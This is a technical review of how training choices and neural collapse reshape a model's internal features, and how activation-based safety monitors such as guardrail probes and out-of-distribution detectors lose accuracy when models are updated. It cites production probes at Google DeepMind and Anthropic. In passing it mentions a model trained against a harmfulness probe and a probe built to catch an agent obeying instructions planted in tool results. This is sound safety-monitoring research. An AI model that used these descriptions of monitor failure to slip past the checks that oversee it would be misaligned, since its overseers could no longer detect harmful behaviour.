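# How training choices change a model's internal features, and what that does to monitors that read them

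## What activation-based monitors read and how they can fail

An activation-based monitor is a detector that reads a neural network's internal activations and raises an alarm when they indicate something its developers want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an input unlike anything in the training data. Most safety filters for language models instead classify the text of the prompt or the reply, often with a second language model, which takes a lot of computation to run on every exchange. An activation-based monitor uses activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation, and it can work before the model starts writing.

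The drawback is that such a monitor is built for one network. Training determines what each internal number means, and developers often fine-tune and replace their models. How far a monitor's test results carry over to the next version depends on how training changes the activations. Training choices that might matter include the optimizer (the rule that updates the network's weights), weight decay (a steady shrinking of those weights), the learning rate and the normalization of activations.

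### Activations, layers and features

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The list a layer produces for a given input is an activation. We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Feature geometry is the arrangement of these points: their directions from the origin, their lengths, how widely they spread, whether they form clusters, and how many dimensions they effectively fill.

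Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector per token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to these vectors, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each vector has 2,048 numbers in the open model Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Whoever builds a monitor has to choose a layer and decide how to handle multiple tokens, for example by averaging their vectors or using only the last one.

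An image classifier ends in a linear layer that computes one number per class, the logit $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Here $h$ is the vector of activations just before that layer, called the penultimate-layer features. Much of the research on unfamiliar inputs concerns these features.

### Three kinds of monitor

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. It computes

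$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

and raises an alarm when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $T$. The vector $w$ picks out one direction in activation space, and the probe ignores everything at right angles to it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, built theirs from 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. They then set $T$ so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it.

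An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number meant to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar, in-distribution (ID) ones. Developers can build one without examples of harm. An anomaly detector is similar. Its developer fits it only to activations regarded as normal, and it flags activations that depart from them.

| Monitor | Score for an activation $h$ | What the developer must estimate, besides a threshold |
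|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | $w \cdot h + b$ | a direction and an offset |
| Maximum logit | $\max_c z_c$ | nothing |
| Energy | $\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | nothing |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$, where $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored training feature | a bank of stored features |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$ | class means $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ |
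| Gaussian anomaly detector | $\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$ | one mean and one covariance of normal activations |

A high maximum logit or energy score indicates a familiar input (many authors define energy with the opposite sign), whereas a high distance indicates an unfamiliar one. The two logit scores need no fitting, but they still depend on the scale of the logits, so a network with larger logits needs a different threshold.

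Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. A departure of 1 from the mean counts as 10 units along a direction where the training features vary by 0.1, but as only 0.2 units where they vary by 5. Directions with little spread therefore dominate the score, and those are the hardest to estimate. The distance also requires estimating many more numbers than a probe does. For activations with 4,096 entries, a probe's direction has 4,096 numbers, while the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. With fewer than 4,096 samples, that matrix can't be inverted to compute the distance unless the developer adds a correction.

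### Measuring a monitor

The usual summary of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $S^+$ is the score of a random positive, such as a harmful prompt, and $S^-$ that of a random negative,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, and the measure doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs often also report FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Papers on probes more often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful cases caught when, for example, only 1% of harmless ones may trigger an alarm. A false positive in FPR95 is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepted, while for a probe it is a harmless prompt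 that triggered an alarm.

A monitor's AUROC can barely change while its recall at a low false-positive rate falls to zero. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Sixty of the harmful prompts outscore every harmless one, and the other 40 outscore 900 of the 1,000. AUROC is (60 × 1,000 + 40 × 900) / 100,000 = 0.960. A threshold that flags ten harmless prompts also flags the top 60 harmful ones, so recall at 1% false positives is 60%. Suppose the model then changes so that 20 of the harmless prompts that already outscored the lower 40 harmful ones now outscore every harmful prompt. The top 60 harmful prompts now outscore 980 harmless prompts instead of 1,000, and AUROC falls only to 0.948. But the 20 highest scores all belong to harmless prompts, so a threshold that flags only ten of them catches no harmful prompts, and recall at 1% false positives is zero.

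A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a mistake could do real damage. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 but caught only about 43% of these conversations at a 1% false positive rate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested the same kind of probe on updated models and found a median loss of 0.014 in AUROC and 0.117 in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

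In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent for signs that it would obey malicious instructions planted in its tool results. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand and considers 38 too few for a firm estimate. False alarms also add up over the course of an agent's task. If a probe wrongly fires on 5% of readings and a harmless task involves ten independent readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%.

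### Frozen and refitted monitors

A frozen monitor is one that a developer fits on one model version and uses on another without changing its direction, offset or threshold. A refitted monitor uses the same method, but the developer estimates its parameters again on the new model. Testing a frozen monitor shows whether an update has changed the activations so much that the old parameters no longer work, while testing a refitted one shows whether the method works as well on a model that was trained differently. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the other. For example, if a newly fitted Mahalanobis detector does worse on a network trained with a different optimizer, we can't infer from this how an old detector would perform after a light fine-tune.

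A frozen monitor can be reused only between closely related models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that separately trained models can differ in width and depth. Even two residual streams of equal width may use different coordinate systems, in which case entry 500 of one vector does not correspond to entry 500 of the other. A new model may therefore need new labelled activations, a new choice of layer, refitting and revalidation.

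How much labeling a new model requires depends on what the monitor is for. If the label describes the prompt ("this asks for malware"), a developer can run the old prompts through the new model and keep the labels. If it describes what the model does, the developer has to make new labels. Bakker and Louizos had to do this in one of their safety tests, where each model wrote its own replies and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged them.

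### How a change of geometry breaks a monitor

**The signal is gone** if the new model no longer represents the property at the layer the monitor reads, or represents it too faintly to use. This could happen when the training loss does not depend on a distinction that the monitor needs. The best-studied candidate for this is neural collapse, in which the activations for each class of inputs converge towards a single point late in training. Refitting the monitor at the same layer cannot help, although another layer may still carry the information.

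**The signal has moved to another direction.** The activations still encode the property, but $w$ no longer points along it. In an extreme case, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a language model against a harmfulness probe. When the probe was refitted from scratch after each update, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over training, while the harmful signal stayed linearly readable. Ordinary updates do not train against a probe, but movement still seems to be more common than erasure. In Duan's tests on fine-tuned models, retraining the probe recovered a median 98% of the AUROC that the frozen one had lost.

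**The scores have shifted past the old threshold.** Here $w$ still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores have shifted or changed scale, so $T$ is in the wrong place. Shire and Kim found two cases that a deployer tracking only AUROC would have missed. When they moved a frozen probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Between two releases of the instruction-tuned model, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

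Shire and Kim report nine cases in which they reset the threshold using the updated model's scores on harmless prompts. The false-positive rate returned to its target in all nine, but recall did not always return to its earlier level. In the base-to-instruct Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset, so a little of the signal had also moved or faded.

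A frozen probe's AUROC drops towards 0.5 whether the model has lost the signal or now represents it differently. Refitting the probe on the model's new activations can show that the signal is still there. If a refitted linear probe also fails, a nonlinear probe or one on another layer might still detect the signal.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each activation has two entries, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. Four harmless prompts lie at (0.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), centered on (1, 0). Four harmful prompts form the same shape around (3, 0). The probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, so its score is $h_1 - 2$, and it raises an alarm when the score is 0 or more. Harmless prompts score between −1.5 and −0.5 and harmful ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the probe classifies all eight correctly.

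Rotating every point a quarter circle anticlockwise moves the cluster centres to (0, 1) and (0, 3). The clusters are as far apart as before, but they now differ only in $h_2$, to which the probe gives zero weight. Both groups get the same four scores, −2.5, −2, −2 and −1.5, and no alarm goes off. A refitted probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -2$ restores every original score.

Rescaling every activation by a factor of 3 moves the harmless scores to between −0.5 and 2.5 and the harmful ones to between 5.5 and 8.5. Every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, but three of the four harmless prompts now trigger the alarm. Halving the activations instead puts the harmful scores between −0.75 and −0.25, so the probe misses all of them. Moving the threshold to 4 after tripling, or to −1 after halving, is enough to separate the two groups again.

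In *merging*, both clusters move to the same centre, (2, 0), and each harmful prompt ends up with the same activations as a harmless one. No probe of any kind can then separate them, even after refitting.

| Change | Harmless flagged | Harmful caught | AUROC | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | – |
| Quarter turn | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | refit the direction |
| Stretch by 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | reset the threshold |
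| Shrink by half | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | reset the threshold |
| Merge | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | none at this layer |

Training can rotate or rescale a network's features without changing its outputs. Suppose training applies the same rotation $R$ to the penultimate-layer features and the final layer's weights. Every logit stays the same, because $(Rw_c) \cdot (Rh) = w_c \cdot h$. Tripling the features and dividing the weights by 3 also leaves the logits unchanged. The maximum-logit and energy scores would stay the same, as would the classifier's accuracy, but a frozen probe on those features would fail, and ordinary performance tests of the model would not reveal it.

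Refitting a Mahalanobis detector also cancels the effect of a rotation or a uniform change of scale. If an invertible matrix $A$ maps every activation $h$ to $Ah$, the means become $A\mu_c$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. In the distance formula, $A$ cancels, so every distance is unchanged. If a refitted Mahalanobis detector does better on one model than on another, the cause must therefore be something other than these two changes, such as merged clusters, a change in the shape of the data, or a covariance estimated too poorly to invert safely.

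### Use at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%. Flash itself, used as a text classifier, had an error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. When the probe handed Flash the 8% of prompts it was least certain about, the combined error was lower than either achieved alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

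The paper deals mostly with changes in the inputs. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed about 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes the few harmful tokens. The selected probe, which scores a prompt by its most suspicious short window of text, missed 3% of attacks in the very long prompts. The paper's main text does not discuss refitting the probes for a new version of Gemini. Its figures suggest that refitting should take little work, because the training set held only 3,175 examples and their labels describe the prompts, so they would still apply.

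Anthropic became interested in activation probes because text classifiers are expensive to run. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the system by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information on biological weapons. Their better probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% the size of the main model. The one that needed the least computation added roughly 0.1% to the total, an illustrative figure because the real architecture is confidential. They judged every detector by AUROC restricted to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable in that range.

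They also standardised the activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. This removes the effect of scale when a developer fits a probe, but it would not protect a frozen probe from a change in scale, because the probe would keep using the old model's mean and standard deviation. They do not discuss refitting for new models either.

A probe later became the first stage of a full production system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything. The development experiments had used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the production probe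 reads activations from Sonnet 4.5. This implies that a new probe was built for the new model, but the main text does not report how the Sonnet 4 probe would have performed on Sonnet 4.5.

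## Neural collapse and how it is measured

In many image classifiers that undergo neural collapse, the penultimate-layer features of each class shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out symmetrically. If the shrinkage is complete, no monitor reading that layer can distinguish two images of the same class.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered the pattern by training networks well past the point where they classified every training image correctly. During this period, which the paper calls the terminal phase of training, the training loss can keep falling because the network can still become more confident in its correct answers. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), momentum and weight decay, and analysed the most accurate one for each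 combination of seven image datasets and three architectures.

### The four properties

Suppose there are $K$ classes with equally many training images. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes. The centred class mean is $\mu_c - \mu_G$. Papyan and colleagues describe four tendencies:

- NC1: each feature vector moves to its class mean, so the spread within classes vanishes.
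- NC2: the centred class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, and lie as far apart as those conditions allow. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- NC3: the final layer's weight vectors $w_c$ line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the classifier's choice comes to match the class with the nearest mean.

For three classes, the frame is an equilateral triangle centred on the origin. The centred means could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each has length 1, and any two are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is −1/2. Under NC3 the weight vectors point in the same three directions. If a new input has features (0.6, 0.3), its inner products with them are 0.60, −0.04 and −0.56, so the network predicts the first class. Its distances to the three means are 0.50, 1.24 and 1.60, so the nearest-mean rule gives the same class.

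The cosine for any number of classes follows from the fact that centred means add up to zero. If they have length 1 and every pair has cosine $a$, the squared length of their sum is

$$K + K(K-1)\,a = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The class means cannot share a lower cosine, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. For 10 classes the cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles.

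### Computing NC1

The usual measure of within-class spread is

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$ over all training examples, where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the example's class. $\Sigma_B$ is the between-class covariance, the average of $(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$ over the classes. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where it is non-zero and ignores the others. $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse, because $K$ centred means span at most $K-1$ dimensions and most networks have more features than that.

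In the three-class example, the between-class variance is 0.5 along each axis. If every class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along both axes, the within-class variance is 0.25, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.5 on each axis. The two ratios add up to 1, and dividing by the number of classes gives an NC1 of 1/3. Shrinking the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers NC1 to about 0.013.

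Because it uses a pseudo-inverse, this formula ignores any direction in which the class means do not differ. Suppose we add a third feature that has the same mean in every class and a standard deviation of 1 within each. NC1 stays at 0.013, even though the features have not shrunk to points and a probe could still read whatever the third one encodes. *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses the simpler ratio $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which counts all directions. Adding the third feature raises this ratio from 0.02 to 1.02. A low NC1 under the usual formula therefore does not establish that a monitor's signal is gone.

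Neither ratio is low when the classes merge. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) points out that NC1 does not fall to zero if all features shrink to one point, because the spread between classes also shrinks.

### Why the pattern is optimal

Most explanations of neural collapse start from a simplified model that Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. It drops every layer before the last and treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable, on the reasoning that a large enough network could produce almost any features. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this model with the usual cross-entropy loss and weight decay. For $n$ examples per class, training minimises

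$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Wh_{c,i}+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ collects all the feature vectors. The penalty on $H$ stands in for weight decay on the missing layers.

If the features of one class differ, replacing each with the class average lowers the total loss. The average cross-entropy cannot rise, because cross-entropy is convex in the features, and the penalty on $H$ falls. The features within each class must therefore be identical at the optimum, which is NC1.

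The other properties come from a trade-off between confidence and vector length. The loss falls as the correct logit pulls ahead of the others, but longer vectors raise the penalty. Aligning each feature with its class's weight vector gives a large correct logit for little length. Since all classes have the same number of examples and the same penalty, the best arrangement is plausibly symmetric, with the classes equally far apart. Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum is a simplex frame if there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes. With more dimensions than classes, there are also no other local minima in which training could get stuck.

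They found collapse in real networks with three different optimizers and took this as evidence that the choice of optimizer matters little. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues later found that the choice matters a good deal when the optimizer applies weight decay in a separate step (*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, 2026).

In a real network, earlier layers have to compute the features from the inputs, and some arrangements of features might require larger weights than others. The simplified model leaves this out. Súkeník and colleagues address it for transformers and residual networks (ResNets), two modern architectures whose blocks each add an update to a running sum. They prove that the best possible solutions get closer to full collapse as the number of blocks $L$ grows, with the remaining distance shrinking roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

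The argument is that a deep residual network can move features with almost no weight penalty. Suppose a one-dimensional network must multiply its input by $e^a$. Each of $L$ blocks can multiply it by $1 + a/L$, which needs a weight of only $a/L$. The total weight penalty is proportional to $L \times (a/L)^2 = a^2/L$, which vanishes as $L$ grows. With enough depth, the earlier layers can put the features wherever the last layer needs them with a negligible penalty, which is the assumption behind the simplified model.

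The proof assumes balanced classes, weight regularization and LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a fixed mean and spread. It also assumes that identical inputs have the same label, which rules out ordinary language-model pretraining, where one text can have many continuations. The main theorem covers blocks with one linear layer. If blocks have two linear layers, as in standard transformers, each weight in the toy example must be about $\sqrt{a/L}$, so the total penalty no longer shrinks with depth. The result then holds only if regularization outside the last layer weakens as depth increases.

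The theorems describe the best solutions but don't show that training finds them. The only support for that is experimental. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on two image datasets and a set of film reviews, and the collapse measures generally improved with depth.

### Feature collapse and dimensional collapse

Despite the similar name, feature collapse is a different phenomenon, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. In the three-class example, neural collapse puts all familiar images at the corners of a triangle. An unfamiliar image might land at the centre, where a distance score would easily flag it, or exactly on a corner, where no score computed from those features could distinguish it from a familiar image. NC1 is the same in both cases because it is computed only from familiar images.

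*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces feature collapse to classifiers that discard much of the information in their inputs. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) measured how severe the problem can be. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and tested whether a detector on the features could recognise photos of house numbers as unfamiliar. One detector had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although the network classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The detector's AUROC was 0.959 on a network constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs. That network also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole gap. Another detector of the same general kind had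 an AUROC of 0.876 without the constraint.

A developer who has examples of unfamiliar inputs can check for feature collapse directly. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) fits a probability density to the features of familiar inputs, then compares the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the two ranges of densities do not overlap, there is no feature collapse. An overlap is less conclusive, because two distant points can have the same density.

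Dimensional collapse means that features vary along only a few directions. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports it in classifiers trained with LogitNorm, a method that normalises logits to reduce overconfidence. Complete neural collapse also limits features to $K-1$ directions, where $K$ is the number of classes. In a ResNet for CIFAR-10, which typically has 512 features, the collapsed class means span nine dimensions. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, they span 999, which is too many to count as dimensional collapse. Dimensional collapse can also occur without neural collapse, for example if all features lie along one line but each class covers a long stretch of it.

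### A matter of degree

Real networks approach neural collapse without reaching it. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained simple networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, ten times each, and averaged the measures at the last hidden layer before and after training.

| Dataset | NC1 before | NC1 after | NC2 before | NC2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
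| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

NC1 fell by a factor of about 300 to 37,000, while NC2, the distance of the class means from a perfect frame, fell by a factor of only three to seven. An NC2 of 0.19 may therefore indicate strong collapse, even though an NC1 of 0.19 would be high for these networks.

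Researchers also have no agreed cutoff for collapse. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) defines its onset as the point where NC1 drops below 0.01. By that standard, the CIFAR-10 networks in the table never collapsed, even though their NC1 fell more than 600-fold. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each value with the one at initialization and with the lowest in any of their runs. This seems more sensible because starting values differ so much between datasets.

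The four properties need not appear together. In one network that Zhao and colleagues trained with AdamW, NC1 was 0.01 and NC2 was 0.14, as low as in any of the networks they compared it with, but NC3 was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 in the others. They also found that NC4 holds whenever training accuracy is close to 100%, regardless of the other measures, so NC4 is weak evidence about geometry.

Some of the pattern appears long before the terminal phase. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) tracked a CIFAR-10 classifier and found that, early in training, the centred features of familiar images were already better aligned with the weight vectors than those of unfamiliar images.

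### Training data and new inputs

Researchers usually compute NC1 on training data, but a monitor has to score new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports measurements on both training and test images for three families of networks, trained on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. Within-class spread became negligible on the training images in many but not all cases, and it never became negligible on the test images.

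Full collapse on new inputs is implausible. If every new image mapped to the point for its correct class, a network trained on only ten images would yield a perfect classifier. A weaker version requires only that each new image map to one of the $K$ points, possibly the wrong one. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 did not satisfy this condition either.

The spread of features on training and test data can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test features became tighter and training features looser. They expect the difference in training features to disappear with unlimited training. At any realistic stopping point, though, the model with the lower training NC1 may have more spread-out features on new inputs.

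Collapse may also destroy information that the training labels leave out. Suppose a network learns only to separate the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 from the four object classes. If its features collapsed fully on new inputs, all animals would share one set of features and all objects another. A classifier reading those features could then correctly identify at most one class in each group, or 20% of images across the ten classes. Hui and colleagues trained a network on a similar two-way task, then fine-tuned versions saved at different stages of training to recognise the eight underlying classes. Versions with stronger collapse on the training data ended up less accurate, though something else that changes with longer training could have contributed.

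Earlier layers may keep more of this information. In a small network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, while the first hidden layer collapsed least. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Jimenez and Katzfuss use this difference between layers to decide where to attach a detector. At each layer they divide within-class variance by total variance and treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Among the layers above that cutoff, they choose the one where a nearest-mean classifier is most accurate.

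## Whether neural collapse helps or harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument that neural collapse helps detection assumes that unfamiliar inputs land in empty parts of the feature space, which they don't do under feature collapse. According to the argument, when the features of familiar inputs shrink into a few tight clusters, most of the space is left empty, and an unfamiliar input that lands there is easy to spot.

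A one-dimensional Mahalanobis detector shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose two classes have means −1 and 1 and the same standard deviation, $s$. The score of an input is $g/s$, where $g$ is its distance from the nearer mean. If familiar features follow a normal distribution within each class, a threshold of 1.96 accepts about 95% of them. Suppose $s$ is 0.3 at first and an unfamiliar input lies at 0.4. Its score is 0.6/0.3 = 2, just above the threshold, so the detector flags it.

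Further training reduces $s$ to 0.1. If the unfamiliar input stays at 0.4, its score rises to 6 and the detector flags it. If training also moves the input to 0.8, the score is 0.2/0.1 = 2, as before. If the input moves to 0.9, the score is 1 and the detector accepts it. NC1 falls from 0.045 to 0.005 in all three cases. Collapse improves detection only if $s$ shrinks by a larger factor than $g$, and NC1 does not measure $g$.

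Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in a theorem in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*. They prove that detection errors vanish as the spread $\sigma$ of familiar scores goes to zero, provided that the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stay at least $\Delta$ apart. If the threshold is halfway between these averages, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of familiar inputs flagged as unfamiliar to $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. But the proof doesn't limit the spread of unfamiliar scores, so a detector could still miss many unfamiliar inputs despite the gap.

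### Hypotheses about where unfamiliar inputs land

Some detectors rest on a specific guess about this. Liu and Qin reason that training pushes familiar features outwards and towards the weight vectors of their classes, whereas nothing pushes unfamiliar features there. Their detector, NCI, computes

$$\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\lVert w_c\rVert + \alpha\lVert h\rVert_1,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, $\mu_G$ is the mean of all training features and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input. The first term measures alignment with the weight vector and the second measures distance from the origin. Liu and Qin added the second because the first is less reliable on networks whose clusters are less distinct, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

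*NECO* (2023) reports that, as training continues, the mean feature vector of unfamiliar data becomes orthogonal to the mean of each familiar class, a further regularity it calls NC5. But the mean reveals little about individual inputs. If equal numbers of unfamiliar images landed on each corner of the simplex frame, their mean would lie at its centre and have no component towards any class, even though every image would coincide with a familiar cluster.

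*BootOOD* (2025) criticises many existing methods for relying on strong assumptions about the angles between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Newer detectors such as *MahaVar* (2026) still build on the geometry of neural collapse.

### Detection and transfer across layers

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured both a benefit and a drawback of collapse. They trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photos in 100 classes, and tested them on eight other datasets, including birds, flowers, pets and aircraft. They measured detection error as the FPR95 of the energy score. To measure transfer error, they trained a probe on the frozen network's features to recognise the new dataset's classes and counted its mistakes.

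Harun and colleagues then compared the layers of one VGG17, a convolutional network, using four of the unfamiliar datasets. NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. The more collapsed layers were therefore better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at supporting new classes. Before computing the correlations, they rescaled the errors on each dataset to run from 0 at the best layer to 1 at the worst, so the correlations don't show how much the errors differed between layers.

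Since no single layer did both jobs well, they built networks with a separate layer for each. The encoder, which is the main part of the network, should keep its features spread out, while the features of a small projector added between the encoder and the final classifier should collapse.

To keep the encoder's features apart, they added a term based on differential entropy, a measure of spread that falls to minus infinity when every class shrinks to a point. They estimate it from the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in a training batch of $N$ examples, after scaling every vector to length 1:

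$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert \bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert\Big).$$

Halving all the nearest-neighbour distances raises this penalty by log 2, or about 0.69, however small the distances already are, so the penalty grows without limit as the features merge. The training loss is the classification loss plus 0.05 times this penalty.

Harun and colleagues set the weights of the projector's two layers to simplex frames, the arrangement that class means approach under NC2, and kept them frozen throughout training. They also normalised the length of the projector's output and replaced batch normalisation in the encoder.

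| Network | Part | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18 | encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18 | projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

The trade-off appears in all three networks. It is smallest in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, where even the projector has a higher NC1 than the VGG17 encoder. Detection is poor even at the best of these layers, which misses 65% of unfamiliar images.

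The benefit also depended heavily on the type of unfamiliar image. In VGG17, moving from the encoder to the projector cut FPR95 from 98.1% to 48.2% on CIFAR-100 images but only from 99.7% to 99.0% on aircraft images, even though the drop in NC1 was the same in both cases.

### Detection across training runs

Layers of one network differ in more than their degree of collapse. For example, later layers are also closer to the logits, from which the energy score is computed. A developer who retrains a model needs to know whether a training run that produces more collapse also produces better detection. Harun and colleagues provide a rough answer by reporting several VGG17 runs in which they changed one part of their method.

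| VGG17 training run | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 0.26 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.32 | 69.7% |
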